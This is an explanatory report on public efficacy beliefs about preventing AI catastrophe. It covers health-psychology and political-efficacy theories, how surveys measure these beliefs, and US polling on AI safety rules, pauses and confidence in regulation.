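# What the public believes can be done about AI catastrophe, and whether people think they can help

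## Response efficacy and self-efficacy: what the terms mean

AI catastrophe means harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. Some researchers think it could result from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Others worry more about what people might do with weaker systems. Proposed remedies include safety rules for AI companies, a pause in development, and a treaty between states. Campaigners for these measures ask the public to sign petitions, write to legislators, move into AI safety work, or raise the subject with friends and family.

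Whether people act on the risk of AI catastrophe depends on more than fear. A person can take the danger seriously, as many people tell pollsters they do, and still think that no law or treaty would prevent it, or that nothing they could do would help bring one about. Psychologists and political scientists study such doubts as efficacy beliefs, which are beliefs about whether an action works or whether one can carry it out. The terms come partly from research on phobias, smoking and disease, and partly from separate research on citizens and government, and they need some adjustment to fit AI.

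### Where the two terms come from

The psychologist Albert Bandura wanted to explain why quite different treatments for phobias all changed behaviour. In *Self-efficacy* (1977), he separated two expectations. An outcome expectancy is a person's estimate that a given behaviour will lead to certain outcomes. An efficacy expectation, now usually called self-efficacy, is the conviction that one can carry out that behaviour successfully. Bandura separated them because people can doubt either one. Someone may be sure that an action works but never try it because they doubt they can do it. What health researchers call response efficacy, the belief that a given response would reduce the threat, developed from outcome expectancy.

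Bandura argued that self-efficacy affects whether people attempt something, how much effort they put in and how long they persist. He thought people also need the skill and a reason to act, and that they often don't do things they know they could do. In his view, self-efficacy can change with people's own successes, watching others, encouragement and their bodily state, and confidence gained at one task carries over most reliably to similar tasks.

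The concept of response efficacy developed in research on fear appeals, which are messages that frighten people in order to change what they do. Rogers (1975) proposed protection motivation theory, which gave a fear appeal three components: how bad the event is, how probable it is, and how well a protective response works. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added self-efficacy as a fourth, using an experiment on 153 undergraduate smokers. Smoking shows why the fourth component is needed, since a smoker can fully accept that quitting prevents cancer but have no confidence in being able to quit.

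In later versions of the theory, a person makes two appraisals, which *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) summarizes in applying the theory to hurricane preparation. The threat appraisal covers severity and one's own vulnerability, which together make up perceived threat. The coping appraisal covers response efficacy, self-efficacy and response cost, which is the time and resources the action takes. The difference between the two appraisals produces the motivation to protect oneself.

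Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why fear appeals so often fail. According to her *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), people first appraise the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop there, as most American householders did with radon, a gas that seeps into homes from the ground and causes lung cancer, even though the test was cheap and simple. If the threat seems serious, they go on to appraise efficacy. Perceived threat determines how strongly they react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to reduce the danger or only their fear. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen buys it, which Witte calls danger control. If they think it is too late for sunscreen, they try not to think about skin cancer, which she calls fear control.

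The switch between the two comes at what Witte calls the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People with high efficacy never reach it, and more threat simply moves them to do more. People with low efficacy reach it at once. Those in between go along with the message up to a moderate level of threat and then give up. Witte put the comparison into a formula:

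discriminating value = standardised efficacy score − standardised threat score

A positive value predicts danger control and a negative value predicts fear control. In a worked example with raw scores, a person whose answers add up to 22 on threat and 7 on efficacy has a value of −15. With an efficacy total of 23, the value would be +1. The formula itself uses standardised scores, which measure each person against the sample average, so roughly half of any sample will fall on the fear control side, however confident or frightened the sample is as a whole. (Witte's two pilot studies split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67.) The formula can therefore be used to rank people within a group, but it can't be used to determine whether the group has passed the critical point.

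When threat is high and efficacy is low, both theories predict little protective action. Under protection motivation theory, a poor coping appraisal keeps the motivation to act weak. Witte expected frightened people to start managing their fear instead of the danger, by avoiding the subject, playing the danger down, or deciding that whoever warned them is trying to manipulate them. A stronger warning would then backfire, because it raises threat without raising efficacy. Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* therefore advises people who write such messages to use fear only where the audience already has high efficacy or where the message can raise it considerably.

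### Collective and political efficacy

Neither theory covers groups or governments in much detail. Other researchers have supplied terms for these, which a dispute over a local bus route can illustrate.

Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can achieve the result. Residents have it if they think that together they can collect five hundred signatures and fill the public seats at the council meeting. Anspach and Draguljic (2025), who study political mobilisation, call much the same belief group efficacy. Collective efficacy can be strong where self-efficacy is weak. A resident who would never take on the council alone may feel quite confident as one of two hundred.

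Internal political efficacy is the belief that one understands politics, or a given issue, well enough to take part. A resident who has read the council's proposal and feels ready to speak about it at the meeting has internal efficacy. It overlaps with self-efficacy, and *Efficacy, Action and Support for Reducing Climate Change Risks* (Bostrom, Hayes and Crosman, 2018) treats the two as counterparts, though they can differ. Almost anyone can sign a petition about AI, but far fewer people would feel able to explain its demands.

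External political efficacy is the belief that government responds to people like oneself. A resident who lacks it may understand a council proposal well but skip the public meeting about it, convinced that the council decided months ago.

Researchers define these terms differently. *Shifting the Dial* (Bhargav and Thaker, 2026) treats internal, external and response efficacy as three dimensions of self-efficacy, whereas Witte treats self-efficacy and response efficacy as separate concepts. In this report, self-efficacy means only the belief that one can personally take the action asked for.

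### Why the health model fits AI badly

Quitting smoking, wearing sunscreen and testing for radon are responses that a person can carry out alone. Radon was, in theory, close to the ideal case. In a passage that Witte quotes, the risk specialist Sandman pointed out that fixing it "offends no industry and costs no jobs" and requires individual rather than government action. Almost none of that holds for AI. Safety rules and a pause would constrain an industry. Only governments and companies can put them into effect, and treaties need states to sign them, so a member of the public who is frightened of superintelligence has no comparable response to carry out alone.

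Such a person can try to influence someone else. Bandura (2018), in *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, calls this proxy agency, in which people who lack direct control over the conditions of their lives try to influence others who have the resources, knowledge and means to act for them. He distinguishes it from individual agency and from collective agency, in which people pool their efforts. A petition for an AI treaty involves both collective and proxy agency, because many people have to sign it and a government then has to act on it.

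The word "response" is ambiguous when applied to AI risk. For a smoker, quitting is both what the message recommends and what lowers the risk. With AI, the message might recommend that a citizen write to the legislature, while the step meant to lower the risk is a law that the legislature passes. A question such as "Would this work?" could refer to the letter or the law, and the answers may well differ.

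The model also fits protest poorly. Witte lists denial, ignoring the reactor, and angry protest as ways that people living next to a nuclear reactor control their fear. Counting protest among these makes sense if the public's role is to follow safety instructions. But if the residents want the reactor shut, protest is an attempt to control the danger, and perhaps the only one open to them. Feldman and Hart (2015) note in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism* that researchers have not typically applied the model to politics, and the reactor example suggests why it can't simply be applied there unchanged.

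Nuclear war is an older case of a catastrophe that individuals could not prevent alone. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, drew on more than fifty studies of how people, mostly Americans, thought about it. About 77 percent supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, yet most wrote no letters, joined no organisations and signed no petitions. Small minorities did act, for opposite reasons. Antinuclear activists thought that citizens working together could help prevent a nuclear war but that nobody could count on surviving one, while survivalists thought that they could survive a war but not that it could be prevented. Survivalists fit the health model because anyone with some money can dig and stock a shelter without waiting for a government. Activists do not fit it, because a freeze needed two governments to agree. Both groups would have said yes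 if asked whether they could "do something about nuclear war", but they would have meant different things by it.

### The chain of three beliefs

Climate change poses the same difficulty, and researchers there have worked out a scheme for it. Hart and Feldman (2016), in *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs*, combine Witte's model with the two kinds of political efficacy, and their reasoning goes in steps. A person may feel able to write to a politician, but whether they do so depends partly on whether they think politicians respond. And even a politician who responds may pass a law that does not solve the problem. Feldman and Hart's shorthand for the three objects of belief is the self, the system and the policy. Applied to AI, this gives a chain:

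1. I can do the act (self-efficacy, and internal political efficacy where the act calls for some understanding).
2. The act moves those in power (external political efficacy, where those in power are governments).
3. What they then do lowers the risk (response efficacy).

The news articles Feldman and Hart wrote for an experiment show how the three beliefs differ. All were about a real US proposal to cut carbon pollution from power plants, which was open to public comment. One version stressed that submitting a comment was easy, another that the Environmental Protection Agency would consider comments before finalizing the rule, and the third that the rule would help slow warming. A reader could believe any one of these claims and reject the other two.

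A person who fears AI catastrophe can likewise stop at any link. For example, a retired nurse wants strict safety rules and thinks her representative would listen, but she stops at the first link because she starts an email and finds that she cannot explain what the rules should require. A software engineer could write the same email in ten minutes and believes that a treaty would work, but he stops at the second link because he assumes that ministers listen to AI companies and not to him. A student has no such doubts about campaigning and expects a national pause to become law, but she stops at the third link because she thinks developers abroad would carry on regardless. All three do nothing, so a survey that recorded only their behaviour could not distinguish between them. Each might be persuaded to act by something different, and help with writing the email, which might persuade the nurse,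 would not persuade the student.

The second link involves more than one belief. *Distinguishing forms of efficacy judgements for large-scale social dilemmas* (Koletsou and Mancy, 2018) separates the belief that one's own action contributes to a collective goal, the belief that people's actions together will achieve it, and collective efficacy, which is the belief that the group is capable of acting. So a person might doubt that enough people will sign a petition about AI, or doubt that a government would care if they did, or believe both of these things but think that one more signature makes no difference. This last doubt is hard to argue with because any single signature makes almost no difference.

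Acts also differ in how many steps separate them from an effect on the risk. Someone who takes a job in technical AI safety research may be working on the risk directly, with less need to persuade legislators. Talking to a friend adds a step, because the friend must then do something too.

It is less clear how the links combine. On a strict reading, every link must hold, so low confidence in one limits the whole chain. Suppose a person is certain that they can write a letter, gives one chance in ten that letters like it will produce a law, and gives even odds that the law would work. Multiplying these gives one chance in twenty that the effort leads to a safer outcome, and more confidence in their letter-writing cannot raise it. Hart and Feldman's statistical analysis instead adds the three beliefs, so strong confidence in one link can make up for weak confidence in another. The two methods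 make different predictions about someone like the engineer, who is sure of the first and third links but has given up on the second. Adding would still predict some willingness to act, while multiplying would predict almost none.

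## How surveys measure efficacy beliefs

A survey needs a separate question for each link in the chain to show which one a person doubts. Existing questionnaires each cover only part of the chain. Health researchers ask whether a protective step works and whether people can take it. Political scientists ask whether people feel able to take part in politics and whether they think government listens. Psychologists who study apocalyptic beliefs have recently begun to ask how much control people feel they have over the end of the world.

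### The Risk Behavior Diagnosis scale

Witte and three colleagues published the Risk Behavior Diagnosis scale in 1996. It came out of Witte's view that health workers should find out, before a campaign begins, whether their audience is controlling the danger or controlling its fear. She advised that if people are already controlling their fear, messages should concentrate on efficacy, because the audience's sense of threat is high enough.

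The scale has twelve statements, three each on susceptibility (one's own chance of being harmed), severity, self-efficacy and response efficacy. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. Researchers rewrite the statements to suit the hazard and the recommended response. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance*, did this in Japan for advice to press hand sanitiser pumps all the way down. The table sets one of their statements for each belief beside a version for AI, where the recommended response is to write to a legislator in support of an AI safety law. The AI statements are illustrations, and the answers come from an imaginary respondent.

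| Belief | COVID-19 statement | Illustrative AI statement | Answers to three such statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | I am at risk of being infected with COVID-19 | I am at risk of being harmed in an AI catastrophe | 4, 4, 3 | 11 |
| Severity | COVID-19 is a serious threat | An AI catastrophe would be serious | 7, 7, 7 | 21 |
| Self-efficacy | I am able to perform the underlined proposal to prevent the infection of COVID-19 | I am able to write to my legislator to help prevent an AI catastrophe | 6, 6, 5 | 17 |
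| Response efficacy | Performing the underlined proposal works in deterring COVID-19 | Writing to my legislator works in deterring an AI catastrophe | 2, 2, 1 | 5 |

This respondent scores 11 + 21 = 32 on threat and 17 + 5 = 22 on efficacy. Her discriminating value, using raw scores, is 22 − 32 = −10, which predicts fear control. But Witte's formula standardises the scores first, and that can reverse the prediction. Suppose that the average person in the sample scores 30 on threat and 18 on efficacy, and that both scores have a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 5. Then:

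standardised threat = (32 − 30) / 5 = +0.4

standardised efficacy = (22 − 18) / 5 = +0.8

discriminating value = 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4

The same twelve answers now predict danger control, because she is slightly more frightened than the rest of the sample but much more confident. Researchers differ in how they handle standardising. *Risk perception related to COVID-19 among the Iranian general population* averaged the two kinds of efficacy, subtracted threat, and took a positive value to mean that a person was likely to protect themselves. Its description of the calculation has no standardising step, so a positive value in one study need not mean the same as in another.

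The total also doesn't show which belief is weak. Our respondent scored 17 out of 21 for self-efficacy and 5 for response efficacy, and someone with the reverse scores would also total 22. She needs a reason to think that letters work, while the other person needs help writing one. People seem to distinguish the two beliefs, at least partly. On average, Japanese respondents in Yang and colleagues' study gave a rating of about 5.6 out of 7 for being able to press the pump properly and 4.8 for whether it would help.

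Subtraction also works poorly for people who see no threat. If the imaginary respondent had answered 1 to all six threat statements, her raw value would be 22 − 6 = +16, a strong prediction of danger control. Yet under Witte's theory, people who see no threat do nothing about it. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020), some researchers have concluded that vulnerability, severity and efficacy should multiply, so that a zero on any of them leaves no motivation. Rogers built multiplication into protection motivation theory in 1975, but he later added severity and vulnerability together because the data did not support the relationships he had predicted. He still expected threat and efficacy to interact.

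Climate research suggests that subtracting threat from efficacy may be wrong in more ordinary cases too. Frantz, Bushkin and O'Keefe (2024), in *Evaluating the usefulness of Protection Motivation Theory for predicting climate change mitigation*, pooled seven online experiments with 3,761 US adults. Higher threat and higher efficacy each predicted stronger intentions to act, and adding an interaction between them explained only another 0.4 percent of the variation. If threat makes people more willing to act, a score that subtracts it will rank some of the most willing people near the bottom.

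A simpler option is to keep the threat and efficacy scores separate. *Risk perception and behavior in Egyptian adolescent pesticide applicators* sorted people into four groups by whether they scored high or low on each, with the cutoff at an average answer of 4 out of 5 ("agree"). (Oddly, it labelled the group with high threat and low efficacy "pro-active".) With a fixed cutoff, a whole sample can fall on one side, and can cross to the other between surveys. This would suit a campaign that wanted to know whether the public as a whole feels helpless about AI, which standardised scores cannot show.

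Severity is likely to be the least informative part of the scale in surveys about AI catastrophe. When Witte tested questions about AIDS, most of her students called it extremely serious whatever message they had read, so the answers barely varied. She then asked them to rank dying from AIDS against drowning, burning, torture and other deaths. Most people would presumably give human extinction the highest severity rating too, and ranking would not help much, since few outcomes are worse. Differences in perceived threat would then come almost entirely from how likely people think a catastrophe is.

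Witte's first evidence that the discriminating value predicts anything came from a pilot study of 40 students. Those with positive values had more favourable attitudes to condoms than those with negative values, but the difference in their intentions to use condoms was not statistically significant. She called the results preliminary.

### Political efficacy questions

The response efficacy statement in the table conflates two links in the chain, because "works" could refer to the letter or to the law. Political scientists ask separately whether government listens and whether people feel competent to approach it.

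Researchers had studied political efficacy since the 1950s but were dissatisfied with their measures of it. In *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study*, Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991) examined four new questions on internal efficacy from a major survey of American voters. People's answers were consistent across the four questions, which measured a single concept distinct from both external efficacy and trust in politics. According to EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, each question has five answers, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and the total score runs from 0 to 16.

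Understanding Society's *Political efficacy module*, part of a large British household survey, has a shorter set that it credits to the American election survey. Two statements cover internal efficacy:

- "I consider myself to be well qualified to participate in politics."
- "I think I am better informed about politics than most people."

Two more cover external efficacy:

- "Public officials don't care much about what people like me think."
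- "People like me don't have any say in what the government does."

Agreement with the internal statements indicates high efficacy, while agreement with the external ones indicates low efficacy. The survey records "strongly agree" as 1 and "strongly disagree" as 5 for every statement, so a researcher who wants high numbers to mean high efficacy must reverse the internal scores. Someone who strongly agrees with all four statements then scores 5 on both internal statements and 1 on both external ones. The software engineer who could easily write the email but thinks that ministers would not listen would get these scores, but so would a respondent who agrees with whatever an interviewer reads out. Including one positive and one negative statement in each pair would help to distinguish these two respondents.

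These questions are about politics in general, and separate questions about AI may be needed. A school governor could reasonably feel well qualified to take part in politics but have no idea what an AI safety law should contain. The comparison with "most people" is also a poor guide, because someone can be better informed than most about a subject few people understand and still feel lost. The external statements mention only officials and government, so they can't show whether people think AI companies would respond to public pressure. None of the four statements covers whether a policy would work once a government had adopted it.

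### The End of World Beliefs Scale

Billet, White and colleagues (2026) studied a subject closer to AI catastrophe in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They developed the End of World Beliefs Scale through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in total, then used it in a main study of 1,409 US adults. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. About a third of the sample thought the world would end in their lifetime.

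The scale has 25 items covering five facets of belief:

- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence one personally has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

After completing the scale, each person read about one randomly assigned category of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants then rated how severe the risk was, how much of its harm they would tolerate, and how far they would support extreme action against it (Petrova, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, 2026). StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) lists spending 10 percent of US GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government among the extreme actions.

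Personal control is the facet closest to an efficacy belief. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, a university account of the study, Billet says that people who feel personal control over the apocalypse are more willing to accept dramatic government and economic interventions. People who thought that God or another supernatural force would cause the end were less willing to support extreme action. This fits the idea that people support prevention more when they think humans can influence the outcome.

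A sense of control may also make danger easier to live with. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. Billet was describing people who hold both beliefs, so the remark doesn't show what a sense of control does by itself. But it is a reason not to assume that people who feel more control will always want less risk.

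The personal control items do not measure self-efficacy as health researchers define it, because they concern influence over an outcome rather than the ability to carry out a particular act. One person might feel in control because they pray, another because they have stocked a shelter, and a third because they campaign for disarmament. Supporting martial law is also different from taking action oneself. In a post for the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, a researcher reported that Americans with an "apocalyptic mindset", meaning extremely negative beliefs about society's future, were less motivated to vote and less likely to take part in politics in other ways. This doesn't contradict Billet's result, because the two studies measured different beliefs. Together, they suggest that someone could favour extreme measures without taking any political action to bring them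 about.

The study provides less evidence about AI than its sample size suggests. If the random assignment split people evenly, about 280 answered about technological risk, a category in which StudyFinds lists both AI and disinformation. Some of them may have been thinking of fake videos rather than the loss of human control. The study was also observational, so an unmeasured trait could explain both people's sense of control and their support for drastic measures.

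### What questions about AI catastrophe could look like

None of these instruments includes a direct question about whether a particular response would prevent AI catastrophe, or whether the respondent could help make that response happen. The Pew Research Center's question on confidence in AI regulation is related, but it does not specify a catastrophe for the regulation to prevent.

The psychologists Schwarzer and Fuchs recommend wording beliefs about outcomes as if-then statements and self-efficacy as a statement of confidence. The items below illustrate this rule with a hypothetical treaty that bans the development of superintelligence and lets inspectors into large data centres. Respondents would first read a short description of the treaty, then rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 7.

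| Belief | Illustrative item |
|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | I am confident that I could write to my legislator this month to ask for the treaty. |
| Internal political efficacy | I am confident that I could explain to my legislator what the treaty should do. |
| External political efficacy | If many people wrote to their legislators to ask for the treaty, then our government would try to negotiate it. |
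| Response efficacy | If the leading AI countries signed the treaty, then an AI catastrophe would become less likely. |

The retired nurse from the earlier example would probably agree with the first item and disagree with the second. The engineer would agree with both and disagree with the third. The third item refers to "many people" because hardly anyone believes a single letter would move a government to act. It doesn't measure whether enough people would write, so a survey measuring collective efficacy would need another item for that.

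Careful wording does not guarantee that respondents will treat the items as different questions. *The role of perceived threat and self-efficacy*, a study of mosquito nets among pregnant women in Uganda, found that answers to the response efficacy items were not very consistent with one another, and that the items overlapped statistically with those for other beliefs. If this can happen with questions about a bed net, it could easily happen with questions about a treaty that does not exist yet. Researchers would need to test the AI items on a small sample before drawing strong conclusions from differences between them.

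### Where the answers can mislead

Many efficacy questions don't specify an action or policy. Frantz and colleagues asked how easy or hard it would be "for you personally to address climate change through your actions", and how effective that would be. One person might answer with recycling in mind and another with standing for election. For AI the range could be wider still, since some people would think of avoiding chatbots and others would think of nothing. Policy questions have the same problem. Someone who doubts that a national pause would work might still trust a treaty that also bound developers abroad, so their answer to a question about "regulation" would depend on which one they had in mind.

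Asking about each response separately makes a questionnaire longer. *Knowledge, risk perception and uptake of COVID-19 vaccination among internally displaced persons*, a study in northeast Nigeria, expanded the Risk Behavior Diagnosis scale from 12 items to 30 to cover masks, hand hygiene, distancing and vaccination separately. A survey that covered petitions, letters to legislators, career changes and conversations with friends in the same way would also need 30 items. Most general polls have no room for that many, but they could ask about one named action instead of "your actions".

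Surveys may also mismeasure efficacy beliefs among people who do not believe in the threat. Frantz and colleagues suspected that climate change deniers might give the highest possible efficacy ratings, since a problem that does not exist is easy to solve. Of the 1,184 deniers in their data, 59 gave the highest rating on every efficacy question. The rest mostly used the whole scale, and deniers as a group gave lower ratings than people who accepted climate change. The researchers excluded the 59 from their main analyses, but including them hardly changed the results.

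This is fairly reassuring, but it doesn't show what the other deniers meant by a low rating. The researchers counted people as deniers if they doubted that the planet was warming or thought the warming was mostly natural. Someone who thought it was mostly natural might consistently say that cutting emissions would achieve nothing. Deniers' ratings of their own effectiveness and of people's in general were also more closely correlated than those of people who accepted climate change (0.72 against 0.49), which might mean they were giving an overall opinion of climate action rather than answering each question separately. In a survey about AI, a low score on the treaty item could likewise come from someone who thinks a catastrophe is unstoppable or from someone who thinks the idea is absurd, and these people would need quite different messages. A researcher can separate them by first asking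 how likely a catastrophe is, then reporting the efficacy answers for each group.

Questions about "control over AI" are also ambiguous because they can refer to control over AI in one's own life or influence over how AI is developed and regulated. Pew's question on personal control is about AI's use in the respondent's own life. A person can switch off an AI feature on their phone or choose a doctor who doesn't use AI, and still have no influence over whether a company builds superintelligence. Conversely, a legislative aide who helps draft AI laws may have an employer who requires all staff to use an AI assistant. A survey that combines the two kinds of control, or treats personal control as a measure of wider influence, may report that people feel able to affect the risk of catastrophe when they only feel able to avoid using AI themselves.

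Finally, most of these studies measure what people intend to do. Yang and colleagues used a single statement about how people would press the sanitiser pump in future, and Frantz and colleagues asked how likely people were to do various things in the next six months, from flying less to contacting an elected official. Stating an intention takes no effort, and someone who has just said that a letter would be easy and effective may feel awkward about saying they won't write one. That would make efficacy look like a better predictor of action than it is.

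Asking people again later is better than asking only once. In her second pilot study, Witte asked students six weeks later whether they had used condoms, and 115 of the original 146 completed this second questionnaire. But people can misreport their behavior, as the researchers in Uganda acknowledged about the women who said they had slept under a net the night before. A better test for petitions is to put a real one at the end of the questionnaire and count the signatures. Career changes are much harder to check because they may take years, and the researcher would have to keep in touch with people throughout.

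## Whether people think anything would work

Most polls about AI ask how worried people are or whether they favour a particular policy, not whether they think the policy would reduce the danger. Someone can support a policy without expecting it to work, just as they can want a lower speed limit on their street and still expect drivers to ignore it. Questions that come closer to measuring response efficacy are rarer, and people's answers to them are much more pessimistic.

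### Concern and support

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of US adults released in September, found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some of them may have been thinking of people misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control, since 52 percent said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

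Support for rules was higher still. Some 86 percent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and only 9 percent were opposed. Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is more informative than if it had only asked whether safety is a good thing. Given four options for the pace of development, about three-quarters of respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop. Forty-seven percent wanted them to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The remaining 23 percent picked one of the other two options or gave no answer.

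*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes similar unease in a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government. Respondents could support that goal without having any idea how a government would achieve it.

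The polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. The bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it, according to the news site Common Dreams. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and third-party voters, and 63 percent among Republicans. The figures cover the pause and the ban together, so they don't show how many people would support only one of them.

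In the Data for Progress poll, 68 percent backed a pause and a ban, while only 30 percent in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to stop. This is probably because Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an alternative, whereas Data for Progress asked whether people supported a single proposal. Support also depended on the alternative in a poll of 1,007 likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. A temporary ban beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17 when those were the only choices, but required safety standards beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66 percent to 21. Many people who support a pause therefore seem to prefer it to doing nothing, but would choose something milder if a pollster offered it.

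Polls that mention rival countries have found different levels of support for slowing AI development. In a Politico poll summarized in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording may explain some of the difference, since "careful" is easier to agree with than "fall behind".

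### Confidence that it would succeed

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Other polls show at least as much doubt about business. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses even somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier.

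Quinnipiac and Pew surveyed different people seven months apart, so we can't tell exactly how many Americans both support safety standards and doubt that the government can regulate AI. But if 86 percent of a population support standards and 67 percent lack confidence in government regulation, at least 53 percent (86 + 67 − 100) must do both. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but only a large change would make this group small.

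People can consistently support a law while doubting that it will work. Suppose two people think safety standards would cost very little, but one gives them an 80 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe and the other only 20 percent. Both would tell a pollster that they support the standards, because even the doubter thinks a small expense is worth a one-in-five chance of avoiding a terrible outcome. High support is therefore compatible with almost any level of response efficacy, the belief that a measure would work, and campaigners who take 86 percent support as a sign of optimism could easily be wrong. Many people in their audience may already agree that there should be rules and want to know why the rules would work.

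It is harder to tell what people doubt when they say they lack confidence. The Pew question doesn't mention catastrophe, so some may have been thinking about privacy. Even someone thinking about catastrophe could mean that the government won't try, that it would write bad rules, or that no rules would help because rivals would build the technology anyway. Only the last is clearly a doubt about the response itself. A government that won't try is a failure at the second link in the chain of three beliefs.

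Such doubts can differ widely, as two Associated Press interviews in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) show. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the president was letting companies do whatever they wanted. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said he could do nothing to control AI, adding, "It's going to evolve." Both might tell Pew that they had little confidence in AI regulation. A president who favoured regulation might change Stewart's answer, but it is less clear that this would change Theusch's.

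Stewart's complaint is common. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters, 76 percent said they put safety ahead of innovation in AI, but only 13 percent thought Donald Trump did. Even among Republicans, 73 percent put safety first and only 28 percent thought Trump did. Much of the gap between support and confidence may therefore come from a belief that the current government has other priorities.

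*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) comes closest to measuring whether people expect prevention to succeed, because it asked for a forecast. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The survey asked about "superhuman AI", roughly meaning superintelligence. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, but 67 percent expected superhuman AI to arrive and only 23 percent thought that something would prevent it. The 23 percent included people who expected the technology to fall short as well as people who expected the government to step in, so the share who expected the government to prevent it was probably smaller.

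A forecast still doesn't measure response efficacy. One respondent might expect superhuman AI because Congress will never pass a ban, but think a ban would work. Another might expect a pause to succeed and companies to then build superhuman AI safely. Both would be among the 67 percent, though neither thinks action is futile. A better clue is that 30 percent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, more than the 23 percent who expected prevention. Even if everyone who expected prevention also wanted it, at least 7 percent of adults would want a permanent ban, or something like it, but not expect one.

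People who scored higher on questions about what AI can already do were less hopeful about prevention. Of the highest scorers, 15 percent expected something to prevent superhuman AI, compared with 31 percent of the lowest scorers. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more hopeful, with 36 percent expecting prevention. High scorers were also older on average, and older people expected prevention less often, so age may explain part of the difference. Still, campaigners have a reason not to assume that teaching people about AI will make them more hopeful.

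### Is it only distrust of government?

The Pew figures may have little to do with AI. Americans who distrust their government, or whichever party is running it, might give the same answer about any subject. Pew asked the same questions in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and the change since then supports part of this explanation.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans and leaners | Democrats and leaners |
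|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In the Pew data, doubt about government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. If people had been judging only whether AI can be regulated, the two parties should have moved in roughly the same direction. Other polls show the same partisan pattern. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll in which 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, but 57 percent of MAGA supporters were confident. Fox says the overall figure has barely changed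 since 2023, but that could hide large opposite shifts like those Pew found.

Worry about AI is less partisan than this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found much less polarization on AI than on immigration, inflation or the economy. So it seems unlikely that Democrats lost confidence in regulation mainly because they changed their minds about the technology.

But party loyalty can't explain all of the doubt. In 2024, 54 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in a government led by their own party, and 61 percent of Republicans did in 2026. Labow reports that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than the share who preferred either one.

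The forecasts in the Future of Life Institute survey are stronger evidence against the sceptic. About as many Democrats (65 percent) as Republicans (67 percent) expected superhuman AI, even though the interviews took place under Trump, when Democrats had less reason to trust the government. If gloom about superhuman AI were only gloom about the president, Democrats should have been much more likely to expect it. Expectations of superhuman AI therefore don't seem to depend much on who is president.

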